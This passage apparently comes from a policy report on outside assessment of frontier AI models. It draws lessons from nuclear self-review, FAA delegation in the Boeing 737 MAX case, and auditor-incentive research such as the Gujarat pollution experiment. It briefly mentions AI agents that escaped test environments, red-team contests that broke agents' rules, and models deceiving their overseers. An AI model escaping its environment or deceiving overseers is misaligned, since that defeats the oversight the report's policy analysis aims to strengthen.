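The companies come closest to meeting the fifth condition. By the time of the accord, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, and the public was angry at the whole industry. These similar incidents also resemble the failure before Three Mile Island, when one operator had a warning that another needed. AI companies could probably copy INPO's prompt sharing of such warnings more easily than the rest of its work, because describing how an agent escaped reveals little about how to train a better one.

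They would also need somebody to run the inspections. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the task force will communicate with the signatories through the Frontier Model Forum. The forum could reasonably carry messages, but it would be a bad inspector. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended an institute like INPO for offshore drilling and said the industry's trade association should not run it, because it also lobbied for the companies. The nuclear industry lobbies through an organisation other than INPO.

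AI has no equivalent of the nuclear industry's regulator, and that gap is the hardest to fill. INPO's members cooperated partly because they feared what the government would do if they didn't. The AI companies signed their accord with an administration that opposes new safety laws, so they have much less to fear. Self-review on INPO's model would therefore need some of the government power that its supporters hope to avoid.

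### Private assessors under either system

Neither government testing nor industry self-review does away with private assessors, and governments already hire them. METR has a small contract with the European AI Office, and the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. In 2025 the British institute backed a public competition run by Gray Swan, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. A government could hardly have employed enough people to make that many attempts itself.

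A contractor that tests models for a government doesn't need the developer's approval to keep its job. If it has the Commission's legal powers behind it, it may not need the developer's permission to see the model either. But it still has to satisfy the government that hires it, and a firm that earned most of its income from CAISI would have done badly in 2026. Contracts with several governments would be safer.

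Under the accord, the companies hire their own assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair. One company could give an experienced team months of access while another paid a consultant to review a few documents, and both would have hired an external auditor by December 31. The auditor's job is also narrow. Controls can work as designed and still miss a danger the company never thought to look for.

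Six contracts, even if they sound compulsory, are too few to build an industry. If the hypothetical firm of twelve specialists won them all, it would have fewer than half the 13 engagements it needs each year to break even. Private assessors could, however, make peer review more practical. INPO reviews nuclear plants with engineers borrowed from other plants, but AI companies won't want to admit a rival's engineers who might learn a training method and take it back to their employer. Assessors who work for none of the developers could instead inspect each company and give the results to a body that its rivals jointly fund.

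## What aviation's system of assessors shows

People who want more outside assessment of AI often point to aviation. Flying is very safe, and nobody can put a new airliner into service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design. The FAA lets the manufacturer's own employees do most of the checking for that approval on its behalf, and independent firms do little of it. Aviation also has something closer to an industry of assessors, but they check airlines rather than aircraft designs.

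### Who checks a new aircraft

A type certificate confirms that an aircraft's design meets the safety rules. A production certificate confirms that the factory can build aircraft to that design, and each finished aircraft gets its own airworthiness certificate. To earn a type certificate, the manufacturer has to show that the design complies with every applicable rule, and the FAA has to find that it does.

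For more than 50 years, the FAA has let private individuals make some of these findings. It appoints engineers, known as designees, to examine and test designs on its behalf. Some work for the manufacturer. Others are independent consultants who can take on any client, according to the *Final Committee Report* on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020 by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. For example, a small company that fits new seats in old aircraft might hire a consultant to confirm that the seats meet the crash rules. Clients still pay these consultants, who are the closest thing American design approval has to a market of private assessors.

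In 2005 the FAA created a broader system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it delegates work to a whole organisation. A manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees, who make findings for the FAA. The company pays them, but they answer to the FAA for this part of their work, according to the law firm Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*. They usually communicate with the agency through a company employee who administers the unit, whereas earlier designees dealt directly with a contact at the FAA. Boeing could choose its own unit members with little FAA involvement because it had long experience of delegated work.

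Delegation makes some sense, because the people who know an aircraft best usually work for its manufacturer. Most other countries' aviation authorities delegate too. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, and from 2010 to 2018 US airlines had only one passenger death. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety, but it failed to do so with the 737 MAX.

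### One function from safety requirement to approval

The MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, changed how it handled. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

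The FAA then asked experts from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to review how the flight controls had been approved. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), contains enough detail to follow MCAS through the approval process.

Engineers first ask what would happen if a function failed. The worse the consequences, the rarer the failure has to be. Boeing classed the loss of MCAS as "minor", which allowed a probability of one in 1,000. A more serious MCAS failure counted as "hazardous" and had to be rarer than one in 10 million. To meet that limit, Boeing's safety assessment multiplied the chance of the failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flying range. The failure itself therefore only had to be rarer than one in 10,000. The reviewers said this was not a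 standard way to show compliance with the rule.

The classification also depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed they would need four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot should have been able to handle. The assumption came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know what is about to go wrong. The reviewers found no studies to support it, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer response times. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

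The manufacturer and the FAA also agree on which rules apply, what evidence will show compliance, and who will judge it. Because the MAX was an update, Boeing had to assess only the parts it had changed and the areas those changes affected. The reviewers thought this approach worked for separate changes but could miss their combined effect. The FAA at first kept responsibility for reviewing the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing's unit.

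Finally, the manufacturer submits its analyses and test results, unit members or FAA engineers make the findings, and the FAA issues the certificate. The MAX received its certificate in March 2017, about five years after Boeing applied.

### What the FAA's engineers didn't know

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a version that could move the stabiliser further at low speeds. This version relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. The committee found that Boeing did not re-evaluate the new version or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed.

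Hours after Boeing's leaders approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA staff involved in flight tests had heard about the change, but that certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training had not, according to Courthouse News. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents describing the change.

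The documents the FAA did receive were hard to use. Boeing spread its description of MCAS across several of them and sent only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late for the FAA to influence the design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots normally use to raise or lower the nose.

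Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. Minutes of a June 2013 meeting include a warning that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed with the plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system. The FAA relied on Boeing to tell it which changes were significant, according to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021).

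The DOT Office of Inspector General nevertheless concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. For anyone designing a similar system, this is more worrying than if Boeing had broken the rules, because it shows that a company can complete every required step while the regulator misunderstands the product, especially if the company decides what the regulator needs to know.

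### Forty-five overseers and 1,500 designees

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Two technical staff covered each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some were new to the work.

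Those engineers also had to make the findings that the FAA had kept for itself. An overseer doesn't need to repeat every check, so a ratio of 1,500 to 45 is not necessarily bad. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator is closely involved. But an agency with too few experienced engineers may delegate even important tasks because nobody is free to do them. The reviewers recommended that the FAA have enough staff to prevent this.

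### How pressure reached the designees

Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, at the height of the MAX certification work. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The programme's leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind people of the schedule.

A unit member with a concern was supposed to try to resolve it inside the unit first. Boeing's guidelines let members contact the FAA directly with technical questions about an accepted method of showing compliance, but they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. That requirement would probably have discouraged calls from members worried about a manager's reaction.

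Unit members noticed the danger. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle-of-attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a unit member again raised the problem of faulty readings. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the FAA never heard about them. The committee documented four cases in which unit members failed to represent the FAA's interests, though not all four cases broke the rules.

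An independent firm might not have been better at spotting the problem. Boeing's employees had years of experience with the aircraft and asked the right question more than a year before the FAA certified it. They needed a safe way to put that question to someone who could hold up the approval. Even that might not have been enough, because FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing. The committee cites disputes over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on Boeing's 787.

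### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and significant changes to them. Before the FAA delegates findings on a new kind of critical feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The act also gives the FAA the final say over who joins a manufacturer's unit, makes it illegal to interfere with the unit's members, and requires the FAA to assign its own specialists to advise them.

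These measures address quite precisely what went wrong with MCAS, but the FAA took years to write them into its main instructions for delegated organisations. It published the revised order on October 1, 2025. PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook* describes the order's protections against interference and its explicit permission for unit members to speak to the FAA. The FAA also has a team that investigates alleged interference, and unit members must take ethics training every year.

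Penalties have been small for a company of Boeing's size. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure, though the act allows larger fines. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and its website still lists two as open, including one to update the rule on changes to old designs.

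Delegation has survived and is expanding. The 2025 order allows approved organisations to test pilots and mechanics, work that individual designees mostly did before. NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) quotes the FAA's reason, that organisations are more efficient to manage than many individuals. Efficiency was also a reason for creating the system in 2005.

The FAA has also returned some authority to Boeing. It had stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found those processes ineffective. The FAA nevertheless let Boeing resume issuing the certificates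 in alternate weeks from September 29, 2025, and said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. The change covers only the final check of each finished aircraft. Returning authority gradually in this way is sensible because the FAA can compare the weeks when it issues certificates with the weeks when Boeing does.

### The audit market that airlines built

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, runs a programme much closer to the market some people want for AI. Airlines often sell seats on each other's flights, so they need to know that their partners are safe. Before 2003 they sent teams to audit one another, and a large airline might have had to answer much the same questions for each partner.

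IATA replaced many of these visits with the IATA Operational Safety Audit. It wrote one set of standards, covering everything from pilot training to maintenance and cargo, and accredited a few specialist firms to audit airlines against them. An airline that fails a mandatory standard must fix the problem before IATA lists the airline on a public registry. Other airlines can then get the audit report, with the audited airline's permission, instead of sending their own teams. IATA's members must stay on the registry, and many non-members choose to be on it.

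For most of the programme's history, each airline chose and paid one of the accredited audit firms. IATA now arranges the audits, focuses them on the risks most relevant to each airline, and assigns auditors supplied by the firms. Airlines still fund the audits, but because they no longer choose their auditors, an auditor has less reason to worry that a strict report will lose the next contract.

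IATA reports fewer accidents among airlines on its audit registry than among others. This is weak evidence that the audits prevent accidents, because well-run airlines are more likely to join. But the audits do avoid duplicated work, and a similar arrangement could work for AI developers. One good audit of a model could serve a hospital, a bank and an insurer that all want to know whether it is safe.

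The number of customers is harder to copy. The registry has more than 400 airlines, most of which need an audit every two years, so auditors have about 200 jobs a year. Six frontier developers would each have to buy more than 30 audits a year to provide as much work. IATA's experience complicates the earlier objection to letting a trade association run inspections. But airlines also have government inspectors, and an airline that recommends an unsafe partner puts its own passengers at risk.

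### Learning from crashes and near-misses

Aviation separates accident investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and publishes their probable causes. It can demand evidence but can't write rules or fine anyone. Since it doesn't approve aircraft, it can criticise the FAA without judging its own work. After a battery fire on a Boeing 787 in 2013, it blamed Boeing's incomplete safety assessment and the FAA's failure to notice the problem.

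The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had much less power, because OpenAI controlled their access. An AI equivalent of the NTSB would decide for itself which incidents to investigate and what evidence it needed.

Aviation also collects reports of accidents that nearly happened. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier after the same misunderstanding. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached pilots at other airlines.

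The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA runs it rather than the FAA because people were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and hazards, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally won't punish someone for an accidental violation that they report promptly, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

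Reporting still depends on people recognising what matters. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew regain control by switching off power to the stabiliser. The captain reported several warning messages but not the unexpected stabiliser movement or the switches that had stopped it, and the next crew didn't know about either.

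### How AI compares

| Feature | Aviation | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal gate before use | The FAA must approve the design and can ground the aircraft later | No approval needed in the United States; the EU can restrict a model but doesn't approve each one in advance |
| Measurable standards | Numerical limits on how often dangerous failures may occur | Companies mostly set their own danger thresholds; few technical standards exist |
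| Pace of change | About five years from application to certificate for the MAX | SecureBio had 15 working days with GPT-6.2 Astra, and new versions arrived during that time |
| Accident data | Decades of investigated crashes and confidential reports | Scattered incident reports, many from the developers themselves; the worst feared accidents have never happened |
| Expert regulator | A large agency, though short of experienced engineers | A small US testing centre without legal powers; an EU office with powers but too few specialists |

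The most important difference is that the law requires aircraft to be certified. Boeing needed its unit members' findings because the FAA would not issue a certificate without them. The internal teams that six AI companies promised under the White House accord resemble Boeing's unit, but no regulator's approval depends on their findings. A government that copied delegation without requiring certification would be giving official status to the industry's review of itself.

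The decision to allow a product into use doesn't have to depend on a single regulator. China, the EU and Canada grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did. AI companies also sell their products in many countries, so a regulator in one large market could require evidence that another had missed or chosen not to ask for.

Aviation's numerical standards won't transfer easily to AI. Engineers can test a part until it breaks and estimate how often it will fail in service. Nobody can yet calculate in the same way how often a model will help a terrorist succeed or deceive the people overseeing it. Even in aviation, the MAX's precise target of one in 10 million rested on an untested guess about pilots. AI evaluators make similar guesses, for example when they treat a low score as proof that a model lacks an ability. They should state such assumptions and test the ones that could change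 their conclusion.

AI regulators can't copy aviation's timetable either, since a model could be obsolete before a five-year approval ended. Even with five years, a late change to MCAS escaped proper review, and an assessor with three weeks faces the same danger. Developers should have to report every significant change made after testing begins, and the assessor should decide which ones require more tests.

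The MAX case also suggests that governments still need their own experts when they rely on private assessors. The FAA had 24 engineers to oversee one manufacturer and still missed the most dangerous feature of its new aircraft. A government that delegated AI testing would need enough specialists to question the assessors' conclusions, and enough access to a developer's staff to learn about concerns left out of reports.

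Like INPO's sharing of warnings, confidential incident reporting would be fairly easy to copy, because it needs neither a licensing system nor agreed measures of danger. The body that collects the reports should have no power to punish the people who send them, just as NASA collects pilots' reports but cannot punish pilots. A regulator would therefore be a poor choice, and so would the Frontier Model Forum, because the people reporting may work for its members.

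## Whether assessors can be honest about the companies that pay them

In most industries with outside assessors, the company being assessed chooses the assessor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. This arrangement, known as assessed-party-pays, is normal in accounting and credit rating, and it will probably be the default for AI audits unless somebody sets up an alternative. Airlines are an exception because they pay for their safety audits but no longer choose their auditors. Researchers have measured how assessed-party-pays affects assessors in several industries, and in India they also changed the arrangement for some factories and compared the results.

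### When honesty pays

Suppose an assessor has found a serious problem in a client's product and must either report it or issue a false pass. Reporting it makes the client more likely to leave. Call this increase in probability *d*, and let *V* be the profit the assessor expects from future assessments of the client. *B* is the profit it expects from any other business with the same client, such as consulting. A false pass protects this income but costs the assessor a loss, *L*, if someone discovers it, which happens with probability *q*. An assessor who cares only about money will be honest when

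*q* × *L* > *d* × (*V* + *B*)

Invented numbers for the twelve-specialist firm imagined earlier illustrate how a false pass could be profitable. Each engagement brings in $500,000 after computing costs, so a client that buys two a year for five years is worth $5 million. If an unfavourable report makes the client 60 percentage points more likely to leave, a false pass saves the firm an expected $3 million. If the false pass were discovered, the firm would lose its other five clients, worth $25 million. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss is only $1.25 million, so the firm makes more by issuing the false pass. Honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of discovery were above 12%.

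| Change to the example | Term it alters | Gain from a false pass ($m) | Expected penalty ($m) | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.00 | 1.25 | No |
| Client also buys consulting worth $20 million in profit | *B* rises from 0 to 20 | 15.00 | 1.25 | No |
| Profit on every engagement doubles | *V* and *L* both double | 6.00 | 2.50 | No |
| Regulator adds a $10 million fine | *L* rises to 35 | 3.00 | 1.75 | No |
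| Assessor must give up the client after two more years | *V* falls to 2 | 1.20 | 1.25 | Barely |
| An outside body assigns assessors | *d* falls to 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | Yes |
| A second team rechecks one assessment in five and catches half the false passes | *q* rises to 14.5% | 3.00 | 3.63 | Yes |

Higher fees alone don't make assessors more honest, because they also make the client more valuable to keep. Consulting for the same client does the most damage. If an assessor stood to lose $20 million in consulting work, the chance of a dishonest report being discovered would have to exceed 60% to keep the assessor honest. Assigning assessors to clients wouldn't solve this, because the client could still cancel the consulting.

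The example assumes that other clients leave when they learn of a false pass, but a false pass might attract clients that want an easy assessment. The penalty then has to come from someone who relies on the report, such as a regulator or an insurer.

Few people do this calculation before signing a report, and many would disclose the problem whatever the consequences for themselves. The formula is more useful for comparing reforms than for predicting what a particular assessor will do.

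### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator must recertify each audit team every two years, a firm can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate.

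In practice, a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements and have a laboratory analyse them. The regulator believed the reports were useless and barely looked at them. In the formula, *L* was nominally large, but *q* was close to zero.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 factories. Half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

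- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency rechecked 20% of the readings. It arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate the rechecks showed them to be.

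Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The changes cut this false reporting by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely.

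Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the researchers had assigned and paid them. They could do honest work under different incentives, although some psychologists have argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They have some weaker evidence that the accuracy payments helped separately. They warn that the results may not apply in other industries. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state.

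Factory inspections for international brands give some support to the finding about payment. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did, and fewer when the individual auditor had visited the factory before. The auditors were not randomly assigned, so the suppliers that paid may have differed in other ways.

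### When clients can shop around

Supporters of a licensed market expect competition to improve assessors' methods. Vehicle testing in New York State shows how competition can also make assessors lenient. Drivers choose which private garage will test their car's emissions, and a car that fails may need expensive repairs. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The state restricted prices, so leniency was one of the few ways to compete.

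The New York study compared existing garages, which may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) found a similar pattern in Sweden, which opened its vehicle inspection market to private firms in 2010.

The evidence from credit ratings is mixed. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the American market until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared industries in which Fitch's market share grew by different amounts. Where its share grew more, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

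Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed this in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They argued that unobserved differences between industries could explain both Fitch's growth and the higher ratings. Once they allowed for such differences, the relationship disappeared.

Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds in the early 1970s. S&P's ratings rose to match after it also began charging issuers. Duflo and colleagues cite a later comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, as the formula would predict.

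Competition can also make assessment stricter. When S&P began rating American insurers in the 1980s, A.M. Best had long dominated that market. *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) found that an insurer needed stronger finances to get a given rating from S&P than to get the equivalent from A.M. Best. Strong insurers wanted a demanding rating because it set them apart from weaker insurers. A careful AI developer might want a strict assessor for the same reason, but only if its customers can tell strict assessors from lenient ones.

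### What changed after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which left companies paying their own auditors but changed almost every term in the formula.

The act reduced *B* by banning auditors from selling their audit clients many other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. It gave the job of hiring the auditor to independent directors, who have less reason than managers to dismiss a strict one. The partner in charge of an audit must now hand over the client after five years. The act also raised both *q* and *L* by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can punish audit firms and inspects the largest ones every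 year and others less often.

Public inspection has the best evidence behind it. Some countries long refused to let the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, inspect their auditors, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these auditors with ones open to inspection. It found that those open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

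Researchers disagree about whether selling consulting to clients makes auditors less independent. In 2002, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought a lot of other services from their auditors. The same year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that such fees did not make auditors less likely to warn that a client might fail. Auditors may resist pressure over a bankruptcy, which everyone will notice, but give way on smaller questions of judgement.

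Rotating partners seems to have achieved less than its supporters hoped. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, found that companies discovered more errors in their earlier accounts after a new partner arrived. But Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), using the board's data, found little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved audits. The firm keeps the client after a rotation, so most of its financial incentive is unchanged. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, had argued for replacing the whole audit firm periodically, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not require it.

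Inspectors also need to keep their plans secret. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board was about to inspect, with help from current and former board employees. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over this and cheating on training exams. An AI assessor that knew which of its reports a second team would recheck could prepare those carefully and neglect the rest.

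### Depending on a company without taking its money

METR avoids the problem of fees by relying on donors. In the formula, *V* then becomes the value of future access, which METR needs to do its research and justify its donors' support. But donors may be more likely than AI companies to abandon an assessor that hides a danger, so METR probably faces a larger penalty for dishonesty.

Donations can also create conflicts of interest. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman illustrates this with a hypothetical AI company that a father and his two children finance and run. The son gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation group, which his father's charity funds. While the group is evaluating the company, the sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

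Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the assessors' own standard, leaves loopholes for conflicts of interest. The standard's employment check misses pending job offers and past consulting, its rules allow donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and it can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also points to people who move between the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations and the industry. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman calls such evaluations captured, but that goes further than the evidence, since a shared history doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. Still, the loopholes matter, and some would be easy to close. Assessors could ban staff from discussing jobs with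 a company they are assessing, and require donors to disclose their investments. Sarbanes-Oxley makes an audit firm give up a client for a year if a member of the audit team becomes one of the client's top executives.

The prospect of being bought can influence an assessor more than any fee. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners still have a lot to lose by offending a likely buyer. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

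Other terms of Apollo's agreement are meant to limit OpenAI's influence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms make it harder for OpenAI to suppress a finding, but they don't oblige it to invite Apollo back after its four months.

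### Who else could pay

Direct fees are the simplest way to fund assessors, and they grow with demand. OpenAI says its payments don't depend on results. That protects an assessor's current fee, but the company could still decline to hire it again. A company could go further by signing a multi-year contract that it can't cancel over an unfavourable report. Credit rating agencies made a related change in 2008, when New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got them to agree to charge issuers up front.

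A pooled fund would take the choice of assessor away from the developer. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide which assessors qualify, and choose and pay them. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

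Even at the lower figure, six companies would contribute $60 million a year, two and a half times the $24 million that six AAL-3 audits would cost at the price assumed earlier. Capital spending is a poor basis for the charge, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their computing power from other companies, and rent isn't capital spending. A charge on all computing spending would be fairer.

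The plan also has the Frontier Model Forum bring together the first members and provide the initial funding. A fund that depends on voluntary contributions would have to keep its contributors happy, and all six might prefer undemanding assessors. A compulsory levy would deal with this, because a company couldn't stop paying after a bad report. Listed companies in the United States already fund the audit regulator this way, through compulsory fees based on their size.

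Government contracts have a similar advantage, as long as the government keeps paying. Donations are the easiest source to start with and could pay for rechecks now, before anyone agrees on a fund or passes a law.

### Using the Gujarat rules with six developers

Frontier AI has about six developers and a handful of capable assessors, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors. There is also much less agreement about what to measure in AI than there was in Gujarat, where two people could measure the pollutant in the same way.

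| Part of the experiment | Could it work for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | In part. The fund could draw from a short list of qualified teams, after letting the developer reject one for a stated reason |
| Payment from a central pool | Yes. Six payers are enough, and a levy would be easy to collect from them |
| Random rechecks | Yes, if the second team checks parts of every report and gets the same access |
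| Pay linked to accuracy | Only where there is a right answer, such as whether a test score is correct |

Random assignment would be weaker than in Gujarat because each assessor would expect to assess every developer again within a few years. All six developers could lobby to keep an assessor known for strictness off the list. Assignments would also have to last two or three years, since a new team needs time to learn how a company works.

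Rechecking one assessment in five would be too little. An assessor who carries out three assessments a year would have a 51% chance of getting through the year without a recheck. It would be better to have another team test ten claims picked at random from every report. If one claim in ten were wrong, this would catch at least one error 65% of the time.

The second team could rerun tests on the same version of the model, or read the original transcripts to see whether they support the report. Judgements such as METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research are harder to recheck, because two honest teams might disagree. Paying assessors for agreement would encourage them to give the answer they expected from the other team. A developer could also prevent a useful recheck by admitting only one team to its offices, so the fund would need a right of access for both teams.

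Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. Factories there reduced their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. The United States has no regulator with similar power over AI developers.

### Accenture as an evaluator of Claude

Anthropic announced on September 18, 2026, that Accenture would evaluate its models. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses, testing their safeguards and assessing whether they behave as intended. Anthropic says it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading.

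Accenture already had a large business built on Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 staff to use Claude. Tens of thousands of its developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "our largest ever deployment". According to Anthropic, the companies also agreed to develop products for banks, hospitals and governments, and to invest together in a centre for designing new ones. Accenture now advertises Cyber.AI, a security product the two launched together.

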